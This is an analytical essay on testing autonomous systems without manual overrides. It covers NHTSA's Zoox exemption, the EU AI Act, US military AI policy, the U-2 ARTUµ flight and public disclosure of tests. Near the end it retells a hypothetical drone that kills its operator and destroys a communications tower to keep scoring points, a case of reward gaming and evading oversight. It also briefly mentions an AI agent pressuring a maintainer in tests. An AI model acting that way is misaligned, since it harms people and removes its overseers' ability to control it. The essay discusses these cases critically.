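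Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, made the same distinction in an interview that Carrier Management (2026) quotes. He was confident that Zoox's systems exceeded the performance required of a compliant vehicle, but added, "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately." This suggests that the finding of equivalent safety depends mainly on the vehicle, and that NHTSA intends to judge the automated driver largely by watching it drive.

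This is partly because the agency has no standard for an automated driver. The law firm Hunton reports that NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to collect data for the first performance standards. Morrison expects the first federal standards before the end of the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *No driver, not even a steering wheel*. The president's term ends in January 2029, after Zoox's exemption expires but before the consortium finishes in about the middle of that year.

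Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes a bill from the House transportation committee, published in May 2026, that would cover commercial vehicles such as trucks. It would require a safety case showing that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The manufacturer would have to explain how the system recognises its operating limits, responds to pedestrians and reaches a safe state. An engineer assessing a vehicle without an override would learn much more from this than from checking whether it has wipers. Efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled by the time the firm wrote its account.

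### Permission that NHTSA can change

Because NHTSA was uncertain about the automated driver, it made Zoox's permission adjustable. It issues Operational Authorizations that set the conditions under which Zoox may run its vehicles, and it can update or expand these authorizations as the technology matures. Zoox can start under a first authorization and ask for changes later. NHTSA had said in its request for comments that it might change such terms by letter and would publish the letters.

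The conditions also require:

- trained remote assistants, available at all times and located in the United States
- notice of major software and hardware releases
- monthly reports on events such as disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations
- prompt reports of incidents, with crash data and video
- public maps of the areas where the vehicles operate.

Under its demonstration exemption, Zoox had to notify NHTSA within one business day of any crash or injury, and within five business days if a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and couldn't continue without help. Its monthly reports covered every unplanned disengagement, every unplanned instruction from remote staff, and any braking harder than 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²). Zoox had to keep video of these events for at least four months.

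These records are valuable because serious crashes are too rare to provide quick evidence. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 10 million miles in two years, far short of the 275 million in RAND's calculation. If Zoox added all 2,500 permitted vehicles at the start of each year, its fleet would cover 375 million miles in two years. Long before then, NHTSA could learn from the reports that vehicles often needed help at a certain junction or braked hard for shadows, and tighten the operating limits without waiting for someone to be hurt.

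Like Waymo's disengagement count, the totals don't show which interventions prevented a collision, and they depend on how readily staff intervene. The required descriptions and video help with both problems, but only if someone at NHTSA has time to examine them.

A written limit also depends on the vehicle or its staff recognising when it applies. Zoox had recently recalled its software because of how its vehicles handled heavy smoke. The 2025 exemption had already barred them from operating in heavy smoke, so the recall suggests that the rule alone did not keep them out.

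NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke Zoox's authorization. Under a condition that Baker Donelson calls a "kill switch", the agency can also order every vehicle to stop operating if there is an imminent safety risk. This fleet-wide shutdown works only as well as the vehicles' engineered fallback. Unless the fault is dangerous enough to justify stopping at once, a command to thousands of vehicles should make them park somewhere safe, to keep them from blocking streets as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

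### Objections in the docket

NHTSA received 120 comments on the petition. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favours limited regulation, supported it. The AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department, which represents transport unions, opposed it in *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026), and several of its arguments concern the missing controls.

The unions feared that passengers might be trapped after a crash or system failure. Zoox had filed a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide and training material for emergency crews. These would help firefighters reach passengers, but people in a burning vehicle may need to get out before anyone arrives. A steering wheel would make little difference, since they would still need working doors.

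The unions also complained that Zoox hadn't given enough detail about its operating limits, and said NHTSA should approve any change to them in advance. The Operational Authorizations largely meet the second demand, because NHTSA decides whether to expand them. The published maps provide some of the missing detail. They show where a vehicle may drive but not how well it handles rain, roadworks or a parade there, and the public versions of Zoox's application and appendices leave out confidential parts.

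The unions warned that someone could interfere with the vehicles through their software and connections. The conditions may increase this cybersecurity risk while reducing the harm from other failures. An attacker who gained access to the system for stopping the whole fleet in an emergency could use it to stop every vehicle. The company would have to protect that system at least as carefully as the driving software.

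The unions' broadest objection was that NHTSA would be "governing by exemption" instead of writing standards for automated vehicles. They quoted the agency's own guidance that exemptions are not a way to excuse designs that are merely inconvenient to bring into compliance. NHTSA granted the exemption with reporting duties intended partly to supply data for a national standard, and it is also proposing changes to the rules on brake pedals and mirrors.

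PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that the ordinary rules may eventually allow robotaxis without brake pedals. Manufacturers would then no longer need an exemption for the missing pedal, and NHTSA could lose its chance to attach conditions to that exemption. The agency could still order recalls, but normally after finding a defect. If it removes the pedal requirement before it has a standard for automated drivers, the vehicles with the fewest human controls could end up with less federal oversight than Zoox has now.

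### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. Levin wrote at the end of July 2026 that Tesla would need an approval similar to Zoox's. Tesla had begun production by then but had not explained how it would get permission.

On 31 July, NHTSA made the exemption route easier by issuing an interim rule that lets vehicles built before an exemption is granted qualify for it. Cybercabs already built could therefore qualify if Tesla applied and NHTSA agreed. An exemption on the same terms as Zoox's would limit Tesla to 2,500 vehicles a year, very few for a mass-market manufacturer. Tesla could instead certify that the Cybercab meets the existing standards, or wait for NHTSA to change them. Zoox's attempt to self-certify led to an investigation, so self-certification would be risky for Tesla unless the Cybercab's design or the rules were different.

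### Aurora's observer

Business partners can also insist on having a person in the vehicle when the law doesn't. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in trucks with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks the truck manufacturer PACCAR asked Aurora to put someone back in that seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although its chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that the company didn't consider this necessary for safety.

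The person was an observer, not a test operator. Aurora stated that its automated system remained responsible for all the driving, including pulling over if something went wrong. The change affected what people saw in the cab more than how the truck worked. It may still have been reasonable for PACCAR, because its name was on a truck with unproven parts and a crash would hurt its reputation.

An observer in the driver's seat can make responsibility less clear. If the truck were about to hit someone, most people would expect the person behind the wheel to brake, whatever their job description said. An observer who braked would also affect the evidence, as any test operator does. Companies that use such observers should specify whether they may intervene and report every intervention.

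### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

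The article requires developers to provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures should match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. A developer could therefore argue that an override would be useless for a decision that takes effect in a few milliseconds. It would be harder to argue that a recruiter doesn't need to be able to reject a program's ranking of job applicants.

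Article 60 covers tests of certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions, outside the supervised programmes that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. It requires, without any such qualification, that the tester be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Among other conditions, the tester needs an approved plan, qualified people to oversee the test and, with limited exceptions, the informed consent of those taking part. A test can normally last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more.

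A test may therefore have to meet a stricter rule on reversal than the finished product. This is reasonable because testers know less about an unfinished system, but it could prevent them from learning how the system performs when nobody can reverse its decisions.

Article 60 requires that a decision can be reversed, but not that anyone reverse it immediately, so the conflict is smaller than it appears. A school testing an AI that marks exams can let it mark every paper without interruption, then have teachers mark them again before any result counts. The engineers see all the program's mistakes without any pupil suffering from them. But if an AI controlling an electricity network cuts off a hospital, an engineer can restore the supply without undoing the harm to a patient whose equipment stopped. It is hard to see how such a decision is "effectively" reversible unless it waits for approval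 or the test leaves the hospital out.

These two articles don't apply to everything in the Act's high-risk category. As first adopted, Article 60 covers testing for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include education, recruitment, policing, border control and safety components of critical infrastructure. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending such testing to AI in regulated products. Cars, including robotaxis, and civil aircraft are subject to separate EU legislation. Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation.

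The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European air force could repeat the U-2 experiment without satisfying Article 60. If it used the same program to search for lost hikers, the exclusion would not cover that use.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III. Amendments that entered into force in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The testing rules in Article 60 are in a separate chapter on innovation, so this delay doesn't by itself postpone them.

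### US military policy and the U-2

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, ten months before the U-2 flight. One of them, "Governable", requires the department to design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The U-2 test didn't clearly conflict with this principle. The requirement to be able to disengage or deactivate an AI applies to deployed systems, and ARTUµ was an experimental program on a training flight. Even in a deployed system, a radar program that the pilot could shut down but not redirect would meet this requirement. Fielding ARTUµ with no way to shut it down would have conflicted with the principle.

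Directive 3000.09 sets the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2012 version, in force during the flight, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is not a requirement for a human in the loop, though people often describe it as one. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it treats weapons with a human override as only one type.

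For many autonomous weapons, the directive requires senior officials to approve the project before development and again before fielding. It also calls for an engineered fallback. If a weapon can't complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended, it should end the engagement or seek further instructions.

ARTUµ fired nothing and the missile strike in the exercise was simulated, so this policy gave no clear reason to forbid the test. In service, such a system could be more closely connected to weapons. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that find, track and prioritise possible targets while a person still chooses which to attack. If ARTUµ had sent the positions of real launchers to a missile battery, officials would have had to ask how much judgement the battery's crew exercised over targets found by a program, because a crew that accepted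 every target would meet the definition while exercising little judgement.

In January 2023 the department replaced the 2012 directive with a version that kept the requirement for human judgement and added that AI in these weapons must be consistent with the 2020 principles. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the department referred to the 2023 version, which indicates it was still current. By then Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued an AI strategy that put much more weight on rapid adoption. A written principle protects weakly if officials have strong reasons to interpret it loosely, so the most important practical questions are who reviews a weapon and whether they can delay it.

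### When a stop button doesn't help

EU machinery law accepts that stopping is sometimes the wrong response. The 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, generally requires an emergency stop device. It makes an exception if the device wouldn't reduce the risk, either because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time or because it wouldn't allow the special measures the danger requires. The directive it replaces has the same exception.

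Suppose a heavy rotor takes eight seconds to stop, and the normal stop control already applies the strongest braking the shaft can withstand. A second stop button wouldn't stop it any sooner. The other part of the exception might apply to a machine whose rollers have caught someone's hand. The person may need the rollers to open or reverse, and stopping them would keep the hand trapped. In both cases the manufacturer has to explain why the stop button that is usually required wouldn't help, and its cost or inconvenience isn't a sufficient reason.

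The regulation also treats an emergency stop as a backup to other protective measures, not a substitute for them. Uber's test in Tempe shows why that is sensible, since the company relied on its operator and left the car's original emergency braking switched off.

For autonomous mobile machines, such as robots that move goods around a warehouse, the regulation limits the supervisor's remote control to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position. Full remote control could create new dangers, because the supervisor may not see everything around the machine. NHTSA gave Zoox's remote assistants a similar role.

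Some medical devices can't safely stop. In a closed-loop device, a sensor measures something in the patient's body and a controller adjusts the treatment automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that manufacturers plan fallback modes for when the automatic control can't work properly, for example when it loses the sensor signal. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it should expect questions when it applies for approval.

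A pump that gives a drug to keep a patient's blood pressure from falling could respond to a sensor failure in several ways. If it stops, the pressure may drop dangerously. It could continue at the last dose, but that dose may be wrong if the sensor was drifting before it failed. It could switch to a dose that a doctor set in advance, though the patient's condition may have changed since. Or it could sound an alarm and hand control to a nurse, who may be in another room. A sensible design might use the preset dose until the nurse arrives. The manufacturer would have to show that the dose is safe for that long and that the alarm still works when the sensor fails.

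### What each regime requires

These rules differ in what they protect and in how much freedom they leave the designer.

| Rule | Main requirement | Can a system without a manual override comply? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's exemption for Zoox | Equivalent overall safety, with remote staff and continuing oversight | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight, including override and stopping where appropriate | Possibly, if the developer can justify it |
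| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Decisions that people can effectively reverse and disregard | Only if they can reverse the decisions in another way |
| US "Governable" principle | A way to disengage or deactivate a deployed system | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Yes, usually after senior review |
| EU Machinery Regulation | An emergency stop, unless it wouldn't reduce the risk | Yes |
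| FDA guidance | A fallback suited to the patient and the fault | Yes, with evidence for the fallback |

Reversing a decision gives the strongest protection when the decision takes effect slowly, as with a job application or an exam result. A way to stop the machine is enough if the machine has a safe state and someone or something stops it in time. Showing equivalent safety requires a good basis for comparison, which NHTSA has for brakes but not yet for automated drivers. A justified fallback is the most flexible requirement and the hardest for an outsider to check, because the regulator must understand the machine almost as well as its designer.

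A system can therefore satisfy one rule and fail another. The AI that cut off the hospital could meet the "Governable" principle by having a working stop button, even though its test violated Article 60 because nobody could reverse the harm. If a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of a Zoox vehicle, a remote assistant has the authority to stop the vehicle but not enough time, so the pedestrian's safety depends on the automated driver that NHTSA is still evaluating.

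## How the choice is explained to the public

Air Force spokesman Josh Benedetti told the Washington Post that the designers of the U-2 system had left out a manual override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". Kahn took this to mean that the Air Force wanted to start a discussion about the limits of automation. Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, gave a different reason in Popular Mechanics. He wrote that ARTUµ's command of the radar had less to do with any one mission than with how fully the military must adopt AI to keep its "decision advantage".

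Roper's reason sounds more like a reason for a demonstration than for a test. A demonstration succeeds if nothing embarrassing happens, whereas people run a test to answer a question, and the answer may disappoint them. The flight may have been both, but wanting to make a point is a poor reason to remove a safeguard, so the public needs to know what the flight was for.

### Roper's argument and Sharkey's objections

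Roper explained his reasoning more fully to the Defense Writers Group. China, he said, has more people, a bigger economy and more science and engineering graduates, so the US has to innovate faster. Pentagon meetings about rival technologies had often ended with the reassurance that American operators had more experience. Roper thought AI might be the first technology to undercut that advantage, because it makes decisions so quickly. He also feared that a military starting late might never catch up, since AI speeds up the development of more AI.

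A journalist asked whether this pressure might push the US into using AI too early, especially in lethal systems. Roper said he didn't fear a loss of ethical standards. He expected rivals to let machines make decisions that the US would not, and said the US would therefore have to work harder to keep both its standards and its ability to win.

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for the group Stop Killer Robots, told Kahn that he saw "a lot of red flags" in the test. The Air Force had presented the flight as reconnaissance, but in the exercise it helped select targets for a missile strike. Sharkey thought letting software direct lethal action was only a small step further. He called Benedetti's explanation disingenuous and saw it as a sign that the military was moving towards aircraft that fly, choose targets and fire by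 themselves. His group argues that such weapons could kill civilians by mistake and make war more likely by reducing its human toll.

Roper and Sharkey agree that the machine is faster than a person, but they disagree about which decisions it should make at that speed. Roper saw the speed as an advantage, while Sharkey objected that "machine speed" makes human oversight meaningless. Adding an override to the radar would not have settled their argument. It would hardly have slowed Roper's programme, and it wouldn't have satisfied Sharkey if the pilot had no time to use it.

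Sharkey's small step is a prediction about policy, and ARTUµ fired no weapons, but Roper's own statements give the prediction some support. He thought AI should not have full control of an aircraft because an enemy could trick it too easily, yet he was ready to let it fly the Skyborg drones alone. He acknowledged that enemy countermeasures might make those drones fail, but said this mattered less because the Air Force could tolerate losing them. That is a reasonable answer to the risk of losing a drone, but not to the risk that an armed drone tricked by an enemy might attack people.

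### What the Air Force left unexplained

Benedetti's statement didn't specify what the Air Force hoped to learn. It might have wanted to know how well ARTUµ divided the radar's time, or how a pilot works with a partner he can't overrule. Aviation Week's view that winning the pilot's trust came before performance suggests the question was about the pilot. Engineers can judge ARTUµ's choices from a record of each decision and its result, but they would have to compare this flight with one where the pilot had an override to learn how its absence affected him.

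Benedetti also did not explain why an override would have prevented the learning. The Air Force could have installed one, asked the pilot to use it only in a real emergency, and, if he never used it, obtained the same record of ARTUµ's decisions. Leaving it out makes more sense if the aim was to see how a pilot behaves when he knows he can't take back control of the radar, but the Air Force never said that this was the aim.

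The Air Force had a good explanation of what limited the risk but was slow to give it. Its press release mentioned neither the missing override nor the limits on what ARTUµ could reach. Breaking Defense noted that the release gave no detail about the "bumpers" on the test, and Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute couldn't tell from it what the AI's boundaries were. Roper described the breaker box to reporters two days after the Breaking Defense article appeared, having already told the public that the pilot couldn't overrule the program.

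### Four common justifications

Developers tend to defend a missing override in four ways. One is to say that the test is bounded, so a failure can't do much harm. To support this, they need to describe the boundary, show that someone has tried to break it and estimate how often it might leak. A bare assurance is worth little after the hacking tests of 2026, in which AI agents reached real companies. Even a sound boundary only limits the harm, so developers still have to show that the test will teach them something they couldn't learn with the override in place.

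The claim that people perform worse than the machine often rests on the wrong comparison. A company may have good evidence that its car crashes less often than human drivers do, which supports replacing those drivers. But the alternative to testing without an override is usually the same car with an operator watching it, so to justify removing the override, the company has to show that its operators cause more harm than they prevent. Most of the drivers in Volvo's experiments avoided the object in their path, and even an unreliable supervisor may be much better than none.

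Delay does harm if the finished system will save lives. Suppose a driverless service would prevent 120 injuries a year in a city, and testing without operators would bring it into use a month earlier, preventing 10 injuries. If the test causes 4 injuries on average, it seems worthwhile. But if there is only a one-in-three chance that the system will ever be good enough to deploy, the expected benefit falls to 3.3 injuries prevented, and the test does more harm than good.

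A developer who relies on this argument must also show that removing the operator saves time, since a serious accident can delay the work. Uber resumed testing only about nine months after the Tempe crash, and Cruise lost its California driverless permits three weeks after its own crash. The poor US road-safety record doesn't settle the matter either. Brooks (2026), testifying to Congress for the Center for Auto Safety, cited the country's high fatality rates while opposing proposals that he said would weaken federal safety powers and remove state and local protections.

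The argument from competition also appears outside the military. In Senate testimony, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) cited its own policy paper, *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles*. To support the argument, a developer would need evidence that a rival is running similar tests, that leaving out the override saves time and that the time saved matters. Roper's comparison of populations and economies provides none of this evidence. Each side can also cite the other as a reason to accept any risk. Roper didn't take the argument that far, since he wanted the US to keep its ethical limits and work harder.

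### People who never agreed to the test

A pilot can accept the risk of a test, although a military pilot may be less free to refuse than a civilian. A robotaxi passenger chooses to get in. The woman Uber's car killed in Tempe made no such choice, and neither did the open-source maintainer whom an AI agent tried to pressure during the British government's tests.

In research ethics, people normally decide for themselves whether to take part in an experiment. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, also asks researchers to weigh benefits against harms and to distribute both fairly. A road test raises the question of fairness because nearby pedestrians bear some of the risk, while much of the benefit goes to the company and future passengers.

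Testers cannot get signed consent from everyone who might cross a street. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test emergency treatments on unconscious patients. US regulations allow some of these trials without consent, on strict conditions. The patient must stand to benefit directly, and an independent board must approve the trial. The researchers must consult the community, publish the plan and its risks beforehand, and publish the results afterwards.

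These regulations don't apply to ordinary road tests, but a car company could easily follow the parts about consultation and publication. Direct benefit is harder to show, because a pedestrian gains nothing from meeting an experimental car unless it is already safer than the car it replaces. Companies often run the test to find out whether it is.

A common reply is that ordinary driving also imposes risk without consent. Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with tired drivers or newly licensed teenagers. This is a good objection to any rule that requires everyone's consent, because such a rule would also ban ordinary traffic.

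The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a different standard in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic roughly meets this standard when the people at risk also benefit from cars, buses and deliveries. A test of a driverless car could meet it too, if the car is no more dangerous than other traffic and the same neighbourhoods don't bear the risk every time.

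Waymo can now support the claim about danger with its record, including its large reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians. A new company can't use that record to justify its own first driverless mile. The comparison with new drivers doesn't help it much either, because society accepts the risk from learners partly on the grounds that an experienced person usually sits beside them and can intervene, sometimes with a second brake pedal.

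### What the polls asked

Elected officials can decide on behalf of people who can't consent individually, so public opinion matters even if the public is wrong about the crash statistics. Several American polls are recent enough to be useful. The polling company YouGov asked about trust in August 2025 and asked a wider range of questions in a second survey, YouGov (2026). James reports a Gallup poll in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, and Bishop (2026) reports a Pew Research Center poll in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, describes the largest of these surveys and the only one with a result on manual control.

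| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,002 adults | How much would you trust a driverless taxi? (paraphrased) | 22% a great deal or a fair amount, 74% not very much or not at all |
| James (Gallup), October 2025 | US adults | Which mix of human-operated and driverless cars would be safest? (paraphrased) | 58% all or mostly human-operated, 19% all or mostly driverless, 21% an equal mix |
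| Bishop (Pew), February 2026 | 5,119 adults | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? (paraphrased) | 23% at least somewhat comfortable, 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | 8,567 adults | Do you want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong? (paraphrased) | About 75% agree |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens | Would you "support or oppose allowing driverless taxis to operate in your city or town?" | 31% support, 51% oppose |

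People can trust self-driving technology and still want an override. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. Some of this gap may exist because people who already felt comfortable were more willing to try one. Yet the two groups were equally likely to want manual control. This suggests that a good safety record may persuade people to ride without convincing them to give up a way to intervene.

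The result doesn't show that three in four people would refuse a vehicle without a steering wheel, because someone may want a control and still accept a ride without one. It also leaves unclear how many would be satisfied with a stop button or a remote worker who could stop the car.

Other surveys make it easy to confuse attitudes to self-driving cars with attitudes to removing the controls. A press release from AAA, the American motoring organisation, begins with vehicles that have no pedals or steering wheel, but its figures are about "self-driving" cars in general. Six in ten people said they would be afraid to ride in one, and 13% would trust the technology. The AAA Foundation (2026) defines its survey categories more carefully, by what the driver has to do. In one category, the car drives itself under some conditions and nobody is expected to take control. Such a car can still have a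 steering wheel, so attitudes to it don't show what people think of removing the wheel.

A poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which FleetOwner reported in 2018, asked more directly about controls. Three in four of its 1,005 respondents said they would be uncomfortable with carmakers disabling controls such as the steering wheel and pedals. The poll is old and was done for a campaign group, but the proportion is close to Batur and Pendyala's.

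People outside the car are at least as uneasy as those inside. In YouGov's 2026 US poll, 62% would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, and 61% would feel unsafe riding in one. Only 26% would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city without them. Sixty-five per cent thought a driverless car was currently less safe to ride in than one driven by an average person, and 7% thought it was safer. Waymo's results suggest that many of the 65% are wrong about Waymo, though they may be right about a company whose cars they know nothing about. Distrust is also common in Britain, where 71% of people polled by Opinium in April 2026 would choose a taxi with a human driver and 8% a driverless one.

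Respondents may not all mean the same thing by "driverless". In October 2025, 10% of Gallup's respondents said they had ridden in a driverless car, but four months later only 5% of Pew's said so. Some people may be counting cars with driver assistance. A poll about a specific test should therefore describe the vehicle and who could stop it before asking whether people accept the test.

### The drone that never attacked its operator

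A vague account can also lead people to believe in a test that never took place. In May 2023 Col. Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone learned to kill its own operator. The Air Force said that it had run no such simulation and that the story was a thought experiment.

In Hamilton's story, the drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, but the operator sometimes refused permission to attack. The drone killed the operator to keep earning points. When trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. This thought experiment is a fair warning about scoring. A program that gains points only for destroying targets misses points when it is ordered to hold fire, so it may learn to prevent the order, though an invented case can't show how likely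 this is.

Hamilton made the story sound like the result of an experiment by saying "we were training it in simulation" and describing the drone's actions in the past tense. A social media post on 1 June then said that the Air Force had trained a drone and that the drone had begun attacking its operators. The post left out the word "simulation", so readers could easily have thought that people had died.

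The correction didn't undo this. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* includes the Air Force's denial near the top, but later describes how the Air Force retrained the drone, as if the simulation had happened. The writer also suggests that the denial might be a cover-up, and asks whether the operator could really block an attack and why the drone was able to fire at friendly forces. A report of a real test would answer those questions, so the lack of answers should have been a sign that there might have been no test.

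### What a useful account would contain

A useful public account would state why the test was run, which control was missing, what protections remained, who was exposed to risk, what would have stopped the test, and what the results were. The Air Force published some of this information about the U-2 test, but spread it across a press release, a magazine article and a briefing.

| Item | What the Air Force made public | What it could have added |
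|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "To provoke thought and learning" | The question the flight was meant to answer |
| Missing control | The pilot couldn't reverse ARTUµ's use of the radar | Whether the pilot or ground staff could switch ARTUµ off |
| Remaining protections | The pilot flew the aircraft, and ARTUµ couldn't reach most of its systems | What would operate the radar if ARTUµ failed |
| People exposed | A pilot was aboard, and the missile strike was simulated | Any added risk to the pilot or people below |
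| Stopping criteria | Nothing | The events that would have ended the exercise |
| Results | ARTUµ "did very well" and the flight met its objectives | Scores, mistakes and moments when the pilot would have chosen differently |

The military has good reasons to keep some details secret, especially scores that would show an enemy how well the radar finds missiles. It could still have published the purpose and the general stopping criteria, and said whether there was an off switch. Roper was considering a challenge at the DEF CON security conference in which hackers would try to defeat ARTUµ. The results would have been much better evidence than praise from the program's sponsor.

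A company testing on public roads has less reason for secrecy and more people to inform, and it should tell them specifically what danger remains. Office workers in the business park should be told that the delivery vehicle stops for pedestrians, but also that it could hit someone at about 11 mph if they step out from behind a parked van, and that control-room staff probably couldn't stop it in time.

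The company should publish the test's purpose, protections and stopping criteria before it starts, and commit to a date for publishing the results. If it waits until afterwards, it can choose a purpose that suits the outcome or quietly drop a test that went badly. The results should include the number of miles or runs as well as the number of failures, because three failures in 100 runs is a much higher rate than three in 100,000.

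Companies have most reason to hide their failures, as Cruise did when it left the dragging out of its reports. In a letter to a Senate committee, Consumer Reports (2026) argued that companies should be able to keep genuine trade secrets confidential, but not safety data or embarrassing incidents. In FOX 4's *Poll* (2026), 80–83% of respondents in Austin, Dallas and Houston wanted driverless-vehicle companies to report every collision to the government. A public account should also include failures that hurt nobody, such as a monitor that acted too late on an empty road, because the same failure could injure someone on a busy one.
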